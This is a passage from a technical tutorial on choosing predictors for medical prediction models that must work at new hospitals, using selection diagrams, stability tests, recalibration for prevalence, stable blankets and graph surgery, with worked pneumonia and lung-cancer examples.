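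A reversed sign suggests that a model may fail but does not prove that it will. A random forest, which is a more flexible type of model, had almost the same AUC at Massachusetts General whether it was trained there or at McLean. Some other models also perform similarly across sites. *Predicting Undesired Treatment Outcomes With Machine Learning in Mental Health Care* describes three models, one from each of three Dutch organisations, that had AUCs between 0.77 and 0.80 when each was tested at all three.

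### From causal graph to selection diagram

The table shows that sites differ but not why, and the reason determines what a model can safely use. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, illustrate this with a treatment trial in Los Angeles whose results are to be applied in New York. The response to the treatment depends on age, which nobody recorded. The researchers have only scores on a language test, which vary with age and differ between the two cities. The recorded data fit two explanations equally well. If New Yorkers are the same age and simply learn languages earlier, the average effect carries over unchanged, but if they are older, it may not.

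Pearl and Bareinboim introduced the selection diagram to make people commit to one account of how populations differ. Each variable V in a causal graph has a mechanism, a rule that sets its value, written V = f(direct causes of V, U), where U is the influences that the graph leaves out. The diagram adds a square selection node to the ordinary graph, with an arrow into V, wherever f or the distribution of U might differ between the populations.

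They developed the diagram for carrying causal effects from one named population to another. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, applied it to prediction models that will go to hospitals nobody has specified yet. In their version a mechanism with a selection node may vary without limit, and each node points at only one variable. The construction goes like this:

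1. Draw the target and everything involved in producing the records, with an arrow into each variable from each of its direct causes. Start from how the records arise, not from which columns happen to be available.
2. Add the causes that nobody measured. If an unrecorded factor affects two variables and the graph omits it, the graph also lacks an open path between them. In Subbaswamy and colleagues' main example the unrecorded factor is smoking, which leads doctors to prescribe aspirin and also causes lung cancer.
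3. Take each variable in turn and ask whether, with the same direct causes, it could come out differently at another site on the list. If it could, add a selection node.
4. Write down a reason for every node left out.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong because a variable can have very different distributions at two sites and still need no node. For example, cloudy lungs are more common where pneumonia is more common, but if pneumonia clouds lungs in the same way at both hospitals, the node belongs further up the graph, on whatever makes pneumonia more common.

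Step 4 matters because leaving out a node assumes that the mechanism is the same at every site on the list, including those that supplied no data. Adding a node is safer, since it assumes only that the mechanism might differ. However, Pearl and Bareinboim point out that if every mechanism had a node, the populations would share no known mechanism, and nothing learned in one could inform predictions in another.

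### A diagram for a chest X-ray model

Suppose a developer has pooled films from several hospitals to train a pneumonia detector for use at others. A simple selection diagram might look like this, with one row per variable:

| Variable | Direct causes | Selection node? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factors, such as age and local outbreaks (partly unmeasured) | None drawn | Yes | Hospitals serve different populations |
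| Pneumonia (the target) | Risk factors | No | Equal risk factors give equal risk anywhere |
| Lung opacity | Pneumonia | No | Infected lungs cloud in the same way anywhere |
| How ill the patient is | Pneumonia, risk factors | No | Physiology does not depend on the hospital |
| Machine, portable or fixed | How ill the patient is | Yes | Hospitals have different machines and different rules for using them |
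| Marker or watermark | Machine | Yes | Departments choose their own |
| Image texture | Machine | Yes | Settings and compression differ |
| Recorded label | Pneumonia, lung opacity | Yes | Reporting habits and labelling software differ |
| Inclusion in the dataset | Recorded label | Yes | Each source picks films in its own way |

The marker has an open path to pneumonia even within one hospital: pneumonia → how ill the patient is → machine → marker. Pooling records adds another link because the selection nodes, though drawn separately, all change together from one hospital to the next. The hospital with more pneumonia therefore always has its own marker. A developer who pools records should either remember this or draw the hospital as a variable, with arrows into every variable that has a selection node.

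The row for inclusion is there because Pearl and Bareinboim's selection nodes represent natural differences between populations, not differences in how researchers drew their samples. Without that row, the diagram could not represent the kind of association that the storage limit created in the earlier example of hospitals A and B.

Some factors in the risk-factor node are unmeasured, so no choice of predictors can close the path from that node to pneumonia. Excluding the marker will therefore not make the predicted risks accurate at every hospital, and they will still need correcting for local prevalence. Lasko and colleagues consider this correction easy, at least in simple linear models.

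The graph has no selection node on lung opacity, which means it assumes that pneumonia produces opacity in the same way at every site. The whole detector depends on this assumption, and a radiologist might well dispute it. If one hospital takes X-rays on arrival and another waits two days, the same disease will look different. The developer could then add the stage of the illness as a variable between pneumonia and opacity, and put the selection node on that variable. A fuller graph would also include other diseases that cloud the lungs, such as heart failure.

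Lasko and colleagues doubt that many missing nodes would survive this sort of questioning. They find it hard to see how any recorded variable could be stable across sites, given how much each site's habits shape the records, and they expect that removing every unstable variable could have "a disastrous effect" on performance. They would instead train one model, refitted at each site, to estimate the patient's underlying condition from the local records, and a second model, shared by all sites, to make predictions from that condition.

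They cite an eye-scan system built this way. Its error rate for referral decisions was 5.5% on the original type of scanner and 46% on a new type. After its developers retrained only the part that maps the tissue layers, the error rate on the new type fell to 3%. This worked because the developers knew which tissue layers mattered and could label them.

Their article is an argument rather than an experiment, and they know of no study that measures how much of the failure at new sites comes from local practice and how much from avoidable errors such as overfitting. The argument seems strongest for orders, codes and prescriptions, which staff decide. It is weaker for a broken bone on an X-ray. In the diagram's terms, they also rely on missing nodes, but place them on the disease rather than the records.

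### Who draws the graph and how to record disagreement

The knowledge behind the X-ray table comes from several people. A radiologist knows what pneumonia looks like, a technician knows which patients get the portable machine, and a data engineer knows what the archive does to the files.

Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection on modern methods*, describe a workshop that brought such people together. Its graphs were for estimating the effect of online consultations in English general practice, but the same method can be used for prediction models. Twenty people, including patients, doctors, a nurse, a pharmacist and NHS commissioners, met online for two and a half hours and split into three groups. They drafted graphs in one session and refined them in another. Afterwards they commented on graphs that the researchers had drawn from published studies, and the researchers combined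 the two sets of graphs.

For the refining session, Rodrigues and colleagues planned to start with an arrow between every pair of variables and ask the group which ones it could remove and how confidently, so that every missing arrow would be a deliberate choice. Nine variables make 36 pairs, and the X-ray table has arrows for only ten of them, so it depends on 26 missing arrows as well as three missing nodes. The plan proved too slow for a half-hour session. The groups spent their time naming common causes, and the researchers had to fill in the remaining arrows later.

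Of the 15 common causes in the graph for hospital use, the experts and the researchers both named seven, such as age and income. Six others, including the doctor's clinical experience, came only from the researchers. The experts added the remaining two, which were the patient's level of English and skill with digital technology. Both groups may have missed other causes.

Rodrigues and colleagues put all 15 into the final graph. A developer can merge graphs in the same way, keeping every arrow and every selection node that anyone proposed. The merged graph makes the fewest assumptions, but it may leave few usable predictors. If two experts draw the same arrow in opposite directions, their graphs can't be merged, because the result would contain a loop. In that case it is better to keep both graphs and work out the exclusions under each. Predictors excluded under both can be dropped without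 further debate, so the experts only need to discuss the rest.

People should draw their graphs separately before they confer, so that such disagreements stay visible. *Building causal models in pain research* describes three graphs, one from published studies, one from researchers and one from people living with chronic pain, that were made independently before being combined. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) scores single arrows from +10 (strong evidence that A lies upstream of B) through 0 (no clear order) to −10 (strong evidence for the reverse). The paper uses this scale to question simulated experts, but it would also suit human ones. A developer could record each expert's score and reason for every contested arrow and selection node.

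Published practice falls well short of this. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* (Deng and Du, 2026) examined 72 graphs from four leading journals. For 50 graphs, the articles did not say what evidence supported the arrows, and only 11 reported any expert involvement. Only 26 articles stated that the researchers had drawn the graph at the design stage, which matters because a graph drawn after the results are known can be adjusted to fit them. An older review, *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, found that only 37% of published graphs included any unmeasured variable. The graphs in both reviews were for estimating effects, and there seems to be no comparable count for prediction models.

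### What the data can test

A graph implies that certain variables are unrelated once others are held fixed, and the developer can check this in the training records. The X-ray table implies that, among patients imaged on the same machine at one hospital, sicker and healthier patients should have the same mix of markers on their films. If sicker patients' films have a different mix, the graph is missing an arrow. *Local habitual movement as a mechanism for Schistosoma mansoni transmission resurgence*, a study of a parasitic infection, reports a check of this kind on a graph drawn from published work and expert opinion.

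The developer can use site labels to test for a missing selection node in a similar way. The test compares a variable across training sites among patients who have the same values for its direct causes, for example how cloudy the lungs are in patients with confirmed pneumonia of the same severity. A clear difference means that the variable needs a selection node or that the graph lacks a cause. Small hospitals may have too little data to reveal a real difference, while very large datasets will reveal differences too small to matter, so the size of the difference is more informative than its statistical significance.

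A graph can pass these tests and still be wrong, because different graphs can imply exactly the same independencies. In the language-test example, two diagrams fit the same data but call for different treatment of the results. No test can check the graph at a hospital that has supplied no records. Vossler, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings*, say that their assumption of a correct expert graph is untestable, and defend it by arguing that clinical notes often state how one event led to another.

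### What algorithms and language models can contribute

Causal discovery algorithms start from the data and search for graphs whose implied independencies match it. Subbaswamy and colleagues mention them as a possible fallback when prior knowledge is lacking. Without further assumptions, the algorithms cannot choose between graphs that fit equally well, so they are more useful for challenging an expert's graph than for replacing it.

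Language models can draw on published medical knowledge instead, but the evidence on how well they do it is mixed. Patel, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference*, asked six models about every pair of variables in a standard eight-variable network of lung diseases, their causes and their symptoms. Most of the models drew too many arrows. Some linked smoking directly to breathlessness, even when given descriptions explaining that the effect ran through disease. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, scored 0.29 out of 1 with bare variable names and 0.84 with descriptions that included causal hints. GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect, but the network, unlike a hospital's own variables, is a well-known teaching example that the model may have seen in training.

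An unnecessary arrow is a safer error than a missing one because it weakens the graph's assumptions, but it can lead a developer to discard good predictors. Gao, Lin and Hu (2026) report in *CausalNHANES* that every model they tested failed on questions where the right answer was that no causal relationship exists. That is a serious weakness for drawing causal graphs, because the missing arrows express the graph's assumptions.

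Language models do better when they have detailed records to read. Vossler and colleagues had a language model read patients' notes and draw a graph of each hospital stay, showing which events had to wait for which others. In a study of eleven proposals for shortening stays at one hospital, its graphs agreed closely with those of human experts. The task was narrower than drawing a selection diagram, and the notes often contained the answer. By contrast, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) tested a language model combined with a discovery algorithm on variable descriptions written by a model that had seen the true graph. The paper warns against treating these descriptions as realistic documentation.

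*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) takes the strict position stated in its title. Developers who find that too strict can still use a language model to suggest variables and find studies while people make the decisions. In *DAGForge*, Sheu, Steigman and colleagues (2026) built a tool along these lines that attaches published evidence to each proposed causal link so that an expert can review it.

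Selection nodes are harder to delegate than arrows. A developer can look up whether pneumonia clouds the lungs in a textbook, but which patients a particular hospital sends to its portable machine may not be written down anywhere, so the developer has to ask someone who works there.

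## Deciding from the graph which predictors to exclude

A selection diagram shows how each predictor connects to the target and which mechanisms vary between sites. To choose which predictors to exclude, a developer can either check each predictor's paths or test whole sets of predictors at once. Both methods give the same result for watermarks and scanner models, but their results differ for legitimate predictors when the disease is more common at some sites than at others. In that case, a developer can easily exclude the wrong predictors.

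### Three classes of predictor

Bellamy and colleagues classify predictors by the open paths that join them to the target:

- A non-shortcut predictor has only open paths that hold at both the training and the deployment sites. Lung opacity is their example.
- A shortcut predictor has at least one open path that does not hold across these sites, as with the watermark.
- An irrelevant predictor, such as the number of ribs, has no open path to the target in the training data.

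A predictor with one site-specific path in the graph is a shortcut, even if it also has a path that reflects the patient's illness. Lactate, for example, builds up in the blood in severe infections. A recorded lactate value helps indicate how ill the patient is, but it also shows that a doctor chose to order the test, and doctors differ in when they order it.

Shortcuts and non-shortcuts can look identical in the training data. Suppose that opacity and a certain watermark each appear independently in 80% of infected films and 10% of uninfected ones. Swapping the two column names would leave the pattern unchanged, so no algorithm could work out from the data which column will fail at the fifth hospital.

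Site labels help only to a limited extent. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams and colleagues, 2019) works through a small example with a target, one cause of it and one effect of it. The effect equals the target plus random noise plus an offset that differs from site to site. All the noise terms have variance 1, and v is the variance of the offset across the training sites. Ordinary regression on the pooled records gives the effect a weight of 1/(2 + v). If the training sites all share one offset, v is 0 and the weight is ½, so at a new site where the offset is 10 units higher, the predictions are 5 units too high. If v is 2, the weight is ¼ and the predictions are still 2.5 units too high. The weight approaches 0 only as v grows without limit.

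Bellamy and colleagues draw three causal structures that can produce a shortcut. Two of them appeared in the watermark example. In one, the target affects the marker through the choice of hospital. In the other, the target and the marker share a cause, such as a local outbreak, only at the training sites.

In the last case, the marker affects the target, but only at the training sites. For example, if the target is an infection that patients catch in hospital and ward 7 has a contaminated tap, a stay on ward 7 causes infection. Ward 7 at another hospital has a clean tap, so the same ward code does not predict infection there. A predictor can therefore be a true cause of the target and still be a shortcut. Bellamy and colleagues do not consider their list complete, and mention that paths with colliders could also change between training and deployment.

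They call their classification qualitative and informal because they don't define a "conserved path" quantitatively. In their clearest cases, an arrow exists at one site and is missing at another, but most real differences are smaller. For example, if pneumonia clouds the lungs in 80% of patients at one hospital and 70% at the next, we can't tell from their definition whether the path counts as conserved.

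### Other formal definitions

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, report that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut, and they describe three lines of work. The first calls a feature a shortcut if it gives high accuracy on data like the training data but fails when the data change. The second, which they trace to Bellamy and colleagues, requires that the feature's link to the label be non-causal. This is a loose reading, since the ward with the bad tap meets Bellamy and colleagues' definition even though its link to the label is causal. The third looks for features that tiny deliberate changes to the input can overturn, and would probably miss a large, visible watermark.

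Li and colleagues add their own relative definition of a shortcut. They compare pairs of records that differ in feature A but agree in feature B, and measure how much more often the model's answers differ within a pair than the true labels do. They then repeat this with A and B exchanged. If the excess is larger for A, then A is a shortcut relative to B. Because this measures a model's mistaken reliance on a feature, a developer can't use it before training a model. They also define a "core" feature as one that matches the true label exactly, which very few medical signs do.

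Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, use conditional independence to split the inputs into a core part and a spurious part. Given the core part, the spurious part adds information about the target during training but not during deployment. They study how to predict which of two search algorithms will do better on a numerical problem. They know the causes completely in this case, because the algorithms use only the ranking of the problem's values, not their size. A model given every feature explained 85% of the variation on ordinary test problems, but only 23% after the researchers stretched the values in ways that preserved their ranking. A model restricted to features that the stretching cannot alter explained 45% both times.

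The definition fits a watermark that is absent at the fifth hospital, but not an association that reverses, as in the X-rays where chest drains and collapsed lungs stopped going together, because a reversed association is still informative. The definition also requires someone to name the core features first, which takes most of the effort with a hospital's records.

### Testing whole sets of predictors

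The selection diagram gives a stricter rule that a developer can apply before training. Let T be the target, S the selection nodes and Z a set of predictors. Subbaswamy and colleagues count Z as stable if T is independent of S given Z, or in symbols

P(T | Z, S) = P(T | Z).

Patients with the same values of Z have the same risk at every site when conditioning on Z closes every path in the graph from a selection node to the target. A mechanism is "conserved" if it has no selection node.

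The lung cancer example of Subbaswamy and colleagues shows how the test works. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves the pain. Smoking causes cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin. Prescribing policy differs between hospitals, so the only selection node points at aspirin. The first four rows of the table cover their version, in which nobody has recorded smoking. The last three rows assume the hospitals record it.

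| Predictors in the model | Open path from prescribing policy to cancer | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Yes |
| Aspirin | policy → aspirin ← smoking → cancer | No |
| Chest pain | policy → aspirin → pain ← cancer | No |
| Aspirin, chest pain | policy → aspirin ← smoking → cancer | No |
| Smoking | None | Yes |
| Smoking, chest pain | policy → aspirin → pain ← cancer | No |
| Smoking, aspirin, chest pain | None | Yes |

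Aspirin is a collider between policy and smoking, so using it as a predictor opens a path between them. At a hospital that gives aspirin to most smokers, patients prescribed aspirin are more likely to smoke and therefore to have cancer, but this may not hold at a hospital with another policy. Chest pain is also unstable, even though cancer causes it in the same way everywhere, because the absence of pain is weaker evidence against cancer where more patients take aspirin.

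Graph pruning means searching for a stable set of predictors and training only on those. The developer goes through the possible sets, discards the unstable ones, and picks the remaining set that predicts best on held-out training records. Eight predictors give 256 sets, which a computer can check in an instant.

Pruning sometimes removes every predictor. In the lung cancer example, the only stable set is the empty one when smoking is unrecorded, so the model gives every patient the same risk. Subbaswamy and colleagues developed graph surgery to recover some of the information that pruning discards. It predicts as if an outside intervention had set aspirin use. If a selection node points at the target, no set of predictors is stable.

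In their later unifying framework, Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that a stable model has the same mean squared error at every site if all relations are linear and all variables are normally distributed around zero. That error can still be high, so a stable model may predict badly at every site.

### Eight predictors for a pneumonia model

Suppose a model will use emergency department records to estimate whether a patient has pneumonia. It is trained on data from several hospitals and will be used unchanged at others. The table shows whether to exclude each of eight candidate predictors, ignoring for now any unmeasured differences in prevalence.

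| Predictor | Direct causes in the graph | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | None drawn | Keep | Hospitals serve different age groups, but the graph assumes equal risk at equal age |
| Oxygen saturation of the blood | How ill the patient is | Keep, if nurses measure it before giving oxygen | Pneumonia lowers it in the same way anywhere |
| Whether lactate was ordered | How ill the patient is, local habit | Exclude | Some hospitals test everyone, others only the sickest |
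| Lactate value | How ill the patient is, whether lactate was ordered | Exclude, unless every site tests every patient | The gaps in the column show whom doctors chose to test |
| Ward code | How ill the patient is, local bed rules | Exclude | The same code means different things at different hospitals |
| Scanner model | Ward, local equipment | Exclude | Sicker patients get certain machines, and hospitals own different ones |
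| Report template phrase | The radiologist's reading, local template | Exclude | Wording follows the department, and the phrase may not exist until someone has read the film |
| Drug given | The doctor's suspicion, local prescribing | Exclude | An antibiotic shows that a doctor already suspects infection |

Age stays even though it has a selection node, because the path from that node to pneumonia runs through age, and using age as a predictor closes it. Oxygen saturation stays because its mechanism does not vary between these hospitals. The mechanism would differ at a deployment hospital at high altitude, where healthy people also have lower readings.

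Most of the excluded predictors have the same causal structure as the lactate order: local habit → order ← how ill the patient is ← pneumonia. The order is a collider, so a model that conditions on it opens a path between local habit and pneumonia. The lactate value is downstream of the order, so using it opens the same path. Replacing missing lactate values with an average would not hide which ones were missing, because a model can learn to recognise the average.

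A complete record of how ill the patient was would close these paths, just as recording smoking does in the cancer example. It would also make the order useless as a predictor if the order depends on nothing else related to pneumonia. Real severity scores are incomplete, so the order still has some predictive value and is still risky.

Changing the target can change a predictor's place in the graph without changing whether it should be excluded. If the target were death within 30 days, the antibiotic would be one of its causes. It would still fail the test, because doctors give it to patients who look worse in ways nobody records, and their rules for giving it differ between hospitals.

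Only two of the eight predictors can be kept without conditions on who gets tested. Lasko and colleagues warned that removing every unstable variable could cause this kind of loss. A real model would have other candidate predictors, such as temperature, breathing rate and the film itself.

### When the disease is more common at some sites

Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and 1.0% of the Indiana films in the study by Zech and colleagues. Imagine that lung opacity had a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 at both, meaning that it appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and is absent in 90% of patients without. Among 1,000 patients at each prevalence:

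| | Prevalence 34.2% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia and opacity | 274 | 8 |
| Pneumonia, clear film | 68 | 2 |
| No pneumonia, but opacity | 66 | 99 |
| No pneumonia, clear film | 592 | 891 |
| Risk of pneumonia given opacity | 81% | 7.5% |
| Risk of pneumonia given a clear film | 10% | 0.2% |

A patient with a clear film at the first hospital is more likely to have pneumonia than a patient with a cloudy film at the second, even though opacity is related to pneumonia in the same way at both hospitals.

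Ploddi and colleagues write that the shortcut predictor is "essentially the same idea as the selection diagram". That is right for watermarks, which fail under both Bellamy and colleagues' classification and the stability test, but wrong for opacity. Under the classification, opacity is not a shortcut, because the path from pneumonia to opacity holds at every hospital. But a model using opacity fails the stability test, because outbreaks and other unmeasured risk factors differ between hospitals and nothing blocks their path to pneumonia. Every set of predictors, including the empty set, fails the test for that reason. A developer who took the result literally would exclude opacity, and the model would then give a risk of 34.2% to every patient at a hospital where 1% have pneumonia.

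The remedy is to keep opacity and recalibrate, which is simplest to calculate in odds. The first hospital's prevalence of 34.2% is odds of 0.342/0.658 = 0.52. Opacity multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.1 = 8 at either hospital, so a patient with opacity at the first has odds of 4.16, or a risk of 81%. At the second hospital, the starting odds are 0.01/0.99 = 0.0101, which is 0.0194 times the first hospital's. Multiplying 4.16 by 0.0194 gives odds of 0.081, or a risk of 7.5%. The same factor corrects every patient's prediction, and the developer needs only the new hospital's prevalence to calculate it.

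This works because the frequency of opacity among patients with pneumonia, and among patients without it, is the same at every site. To confirm this from the graph, the developer reverses the independence test and checks whether predictors that are effects of the target are independent of the selection nodes, given the target and any of its causes that the model uses. Opacity passes this test, but the watermark does not.

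Recalibration cannot replace exclusion, because it multiplies every patient's predicted odds by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged. A watermark raises the predicted odds of only some patients, so no single factor can undo its effect.

van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, generalises the point. In diagnosis the target usually causes the predictors. If only the prevalence changes, AUC stays the same and calibration breaks. In prognosis the predictors usually cause the target. If only the mix of patients changes, a well-calibrated model stays calibrated, while AUC may rise or fall.

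Van Amsterdam checked this against 1,170 external tests of 342 cardiovascular prediction models from a public registry. The variance of the change in AUC between the original study and the external test was about 8.2 times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). The direction fits the theory, but only 11 of the models were diagnostic, with 16 tests between them, and the registry lacked the figures needed to check the theory's prediction about calibration.

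The theory also helps interpret an external test of a diagnostic model. If AUC is stable but calibration is poor, a difference in prevalence is a likely explanation. If both are stable, the new site may be very similar to the old one, so the test provides little evidence about sites that differ. If AUC falls, something other than prevalence has changed, and a shortcut is one possible cause.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) found that recalibrating for prevalence worked well in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*. They trained networks on 30 medical image tasks, then made some classes up to ten times as common as others in the test data. Calibration got worse as the imbalance grew. They then refitted a simple adjustment of the networks' outputs on the development data, weighting each class by its expected deployment prevalence divided by its development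 prevalence. This kept calibration error close to zero and lowered the average penalty for wrong decisions by 25%. The method needed no labelled images from the new setting and still worked when the prevalence estimates were slightly off. However, only one of 53 papers that had used the same datasets since 2020 mentioned recalibration.

Godau and colleagues changed only the class frequencies, but real hospitals also differ in other ways. Van Amsterdam acknowledges that reviews of diagnostic models find that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence. If a hospital that receives referrals sees both more pneumonia and more advanced pneumonia, which is easier to spot, correcting for prevalence alone is not enough.

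### Keeping only causes

Some developers prefer a simpler rule to a search through sets of predictors, and the simplest is to keep only causes of the target. This rule is appealing because of the idea that the mechanism by which a cause produces its effect does not depend on how common the cause is.

*Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling* (Piccininni, Konigorski and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two models for Alzheimer's disease. One uses a gene variant, APOE ε4, that helps cause the disease. If the variant is more common in a new population but acts in the same way, carriers have the same risk as before, and the model stays correct. The other model uses a high level of tau protein in the fluid around the brain and spine, which is an effect of the disease. Where high tau is more or less common, the share of high-tau patients who have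 Alzheimer's will probably differ too, even if the disease raises tau in the same way. Piccininni and colleagues stress that both examples assume no common causes.

This paper argues that a model based on a single cause is likely to transfer better than one based on a single effect. For choosing among many predictors, it recommends the Markov blanket, which includes effects. Ploddi and colleagues overstate its position when they credit it with the rule of choosing only causes.

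The rule does badly in diagnosis because doctors diagnose mostly from the effects of a disease. For example, a risk factor might be present in half the population and double the risk of a disease with 5% prevalence. Two thirds of people with the disease would then have the factor, and 51% of people without the disease would lack it. The factor's AUC is the average of the two, about 0.59. By the same formula, the hypothetical opacity sign has an AUC of 0.85. A model that keeps the risk factor and discards the film may transfer well, but it will diagnose poorly.

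Causes are not always safe either. The ward with the contaminated tap is a cause at only one hospital. The antibiotic in the model of 30-day mortality is a cause at every hospital, but doctors choose who gets it by local rules. So even for prognosis, the rule is not enough without the selection diagram. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt tested models restricted to causes on 16 tabular prediction tasks.

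### Keeping the Markov blanket

The Markov blanket of a target is the smallest set of variables that, once known, leaves the other variables with no further information about the target. In a causal graph with every variable recorded, it consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Aspirin belongs to the last group in the cancer example. It does not cause cancer, but knowing whether a patient takes it helps in interpreting chest pain.

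Piccininni and colleagues tested the blanket in a simulation. They generated 100,000 random graphs with 25 variables, simulated 10,000 records from each and chose one variable as the target. They then compared eight ways of building a model by their calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed risk. All eight methods gave a usable result in 62,159 of the datasets, and the table shows four of the methods.

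| Model | Average number of predictors | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the Markov blanket | 4.1 | 0.0196 |
| Logistic regression on all variables | 24 | 0.0198 |
| Logistic regression on direct causes only | 1.9 | 0.0221 |
| Random forest on all variables | 24 | 0.0405 |

The model using only the Markov blanket did as well as the model using all the predictors, with about a sixth as many. The model using only direct causes did slightly worse, and in 37,272 of the 100,000 datasets it had no predictors because the target had no causes. The comparison probably makes the causes-only rule look better than it is, because it measured calibration and not ranking. A model with few predictors can be well calibrated but barely distinguish between patients.

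These results do not show how the models would perform at new sites. Piccininni and colleagues tested each model on records from the same graph that had produced its training data, so no mechanism changed between training and testing. They also gave the Markov blanket models the true graph, which no developer has. The simulation supports using the Markov blanket to choose a short list of predictors for one setting.

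Across several sites the blanket can contain shortcuts, because a direct effect of the target belongs to it however much its mechanism varies. Pfister and colleagues correct this with what they call the stable blanket. The developer

1. finds every direct effect of the target that has a selection node,
2. removes those effects and everything downstream of them, and
3. keeps the smallest set of the remaining variables that makes the rest of them uninformative about the target.

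They prove that no stable set predicts with a smaller mean squared error than the stable blanket, if every variable is recorded and no selection node points at the target. The stable blanket is the whole Markov blanket when nothing varies between sites, and shrinks to the direct causes when every mechanism except the target's own varies. Using only the direct causes is therefore right in that worst case, but too strict when fewer mechanisms vary.

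In the cancer example with smoking recorded, the Markov blanket is smoking, chest pain and aspirin. The selection node points at aspirin, which is not an effect of cancer, so all three stay. If hospitals also ask about pain in different ways, chest pain gets a selection node too and is excluded. Without chest pain, aspirin adds no information about cancer once smoking is known, so only smoking remains.

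*Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Xiang, 2026) extends the method to graphs that contain unrecorded variables. Some of these graphs have no stable set that is useful for several sites. In others, the developer has to add predictors that have no direct connection to the target, to make up for the unrecorded variables. Hospital records always omit some variables, so a developer should run the stability test on the final set even after following the three steps.

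### Common mistakes

Deleting the column that names the hospital, probably the most common precaution against site shortcuts, does little on its own. In the earlier dataset from hospitals A and B, 100 of A's 1,000 films and 100 of B's 200 films show an infected patient. If 90% of B's reports and 10% of A's contain a template phrase, regardless of infection, then 36% of the films whose reports contain the phrase show infection (100 of 280), compared with 11% of the other films (100 of 920). With the hospital column gone, a model will use the phrase as a substitute for the hospital.

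The phrase is associated with the infection rate through the hospital (phrase ← hospital → infection rate). Deleting the hospital column leaves this path open because the model can no longer condition on the hospital. Keeping the column during training is not a full solution, because the model then needs a hospital value as input even for hospitals that were not in the training data. The developer also has to find and exclude the predictors that can substitute for the hospital column, which in hospital records include ward codes, order sets, units of measurement and patterns of missing values.

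Judging each predictor alone is also a mistake. In the cancer example with smoking recorded, smoking, chest pain and aspirin are stable together, but smoking and chest pain are unstable without aspirin. A reviewer might still exclude aspirin because prescribing varies, and keep the other two because their mechanisms don't. Combining sets that have passed the test is no safer, since Pfister and colleagues note that the union of two stable sets need not be stable. For example, a path with two colliders stays closed if the model uses only one of them but opens if it uses both.

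Developers also discard real causes because their frequency differs between sites. Suppose 30% of older patients and 5% of younger ones have a disease, and a blood test has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 in both groups. Older patients make up half of the patients at hospital A and a tenth of those at hospital B.

| Risk after a positive test | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
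| Age not used | 63% | 39% |
| Older patients | 77% | 77% |
| Younger patients | 30% | 30% |

A model trained at A without age would predict a 63% risk for patients at B whose average risk is 39%. With age, its predictions would be correct at both hospitals without recalibration. Age looks like a site marker in a table of differences between hospitals, and a program that removes every predictor that identifies the site would remove age.

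Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, study this case using heart disease and the electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Body mass index affects both the recording and the risk of a thickened heart wall. They show that a model using only the recording is generally unstable when the distribution of body mass index changes, and that adding body mass index as an input makes it stable. They also find that many published models use only the recording, even when age, sex and body mass index are available.

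In one simulation by Blaas and colleagues, 40% of the training patients had such a risk factor. The model that ignored the factor did worse than guessing once more than 80% of patients had it, while the model that included it continued to match the best possible model. This was an extreme case, because they chose the numbers so that the signal pointed in opposite directions in patients with and without the factor. In a milder simulation, leaving the factor out made almost no difference.

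They also simulated a variable that does not cause the disease but is associated with it through an unmeasured common cause, where the strength of the association changes from place to place. Including this variable could make the model less robust than ignoring it. The training data may look the same whether or not the variable causes the disease, so the choice to include it depends on whether an expert can defend the arrow from the variable to the disease.

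## Keeping the stable part of an unstable predictor

Excluding a predictor discards all its information about the target, including any that would hold at every hospital. In an extreme example from Subbaswamy and colleagues, the target is lung cancer and smoking is not recorded. Using either aspirin or chest pain as a predictor then opens a path from local prescribing policy to cancer, so pruning leaves no predictors. The model therefore cannot use the fact that cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it, in the same way everywhere.

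Graph surgery keeps both facts and removes only the influence of local prescribing. Other researchers correct the predictor itself, build new predictors from it, or fit a term for each site, then average over the sites.

### Deriving the surgery estimator

Let T be lung cancer, C chest pain, A aspirin and K smoking, which is unrecorded. The arrows are K → T, K → A (smokers are prone to heart disease, so doctors prescribe them aspirin), T → C and A → C. The only selection node points at A.

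The graph splits the probability of a complete record into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's direct causes:

P(K) × P(T | K) × P(A | K) × P(C | T, A).

Only the prescribing policy, P(A | K), differs between hospitals. An ordinary model estimates P(T | C, A), which is proportional to P(T, A) × P(C | T, A). P(T, A) is the product of the first three factors, summed over smokers and non-smokers. The prescribing policy is one of those factors, so the ordinary model's estimate depends on it.

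Surgery deletes P(A | K). This amounts to an imagined intervention, written do(A), in which someone from outside sets each patient's aspirin use to the value in the record. In the graph, the intervention cuts every arrow into aspirin. Adding up P(K) × P(T | K) for smokers and non-smokers now gives P(T), the overall share of patients with cancer, so

P(T | C, do(A)) ∝ P(T) × P(C | T, A).

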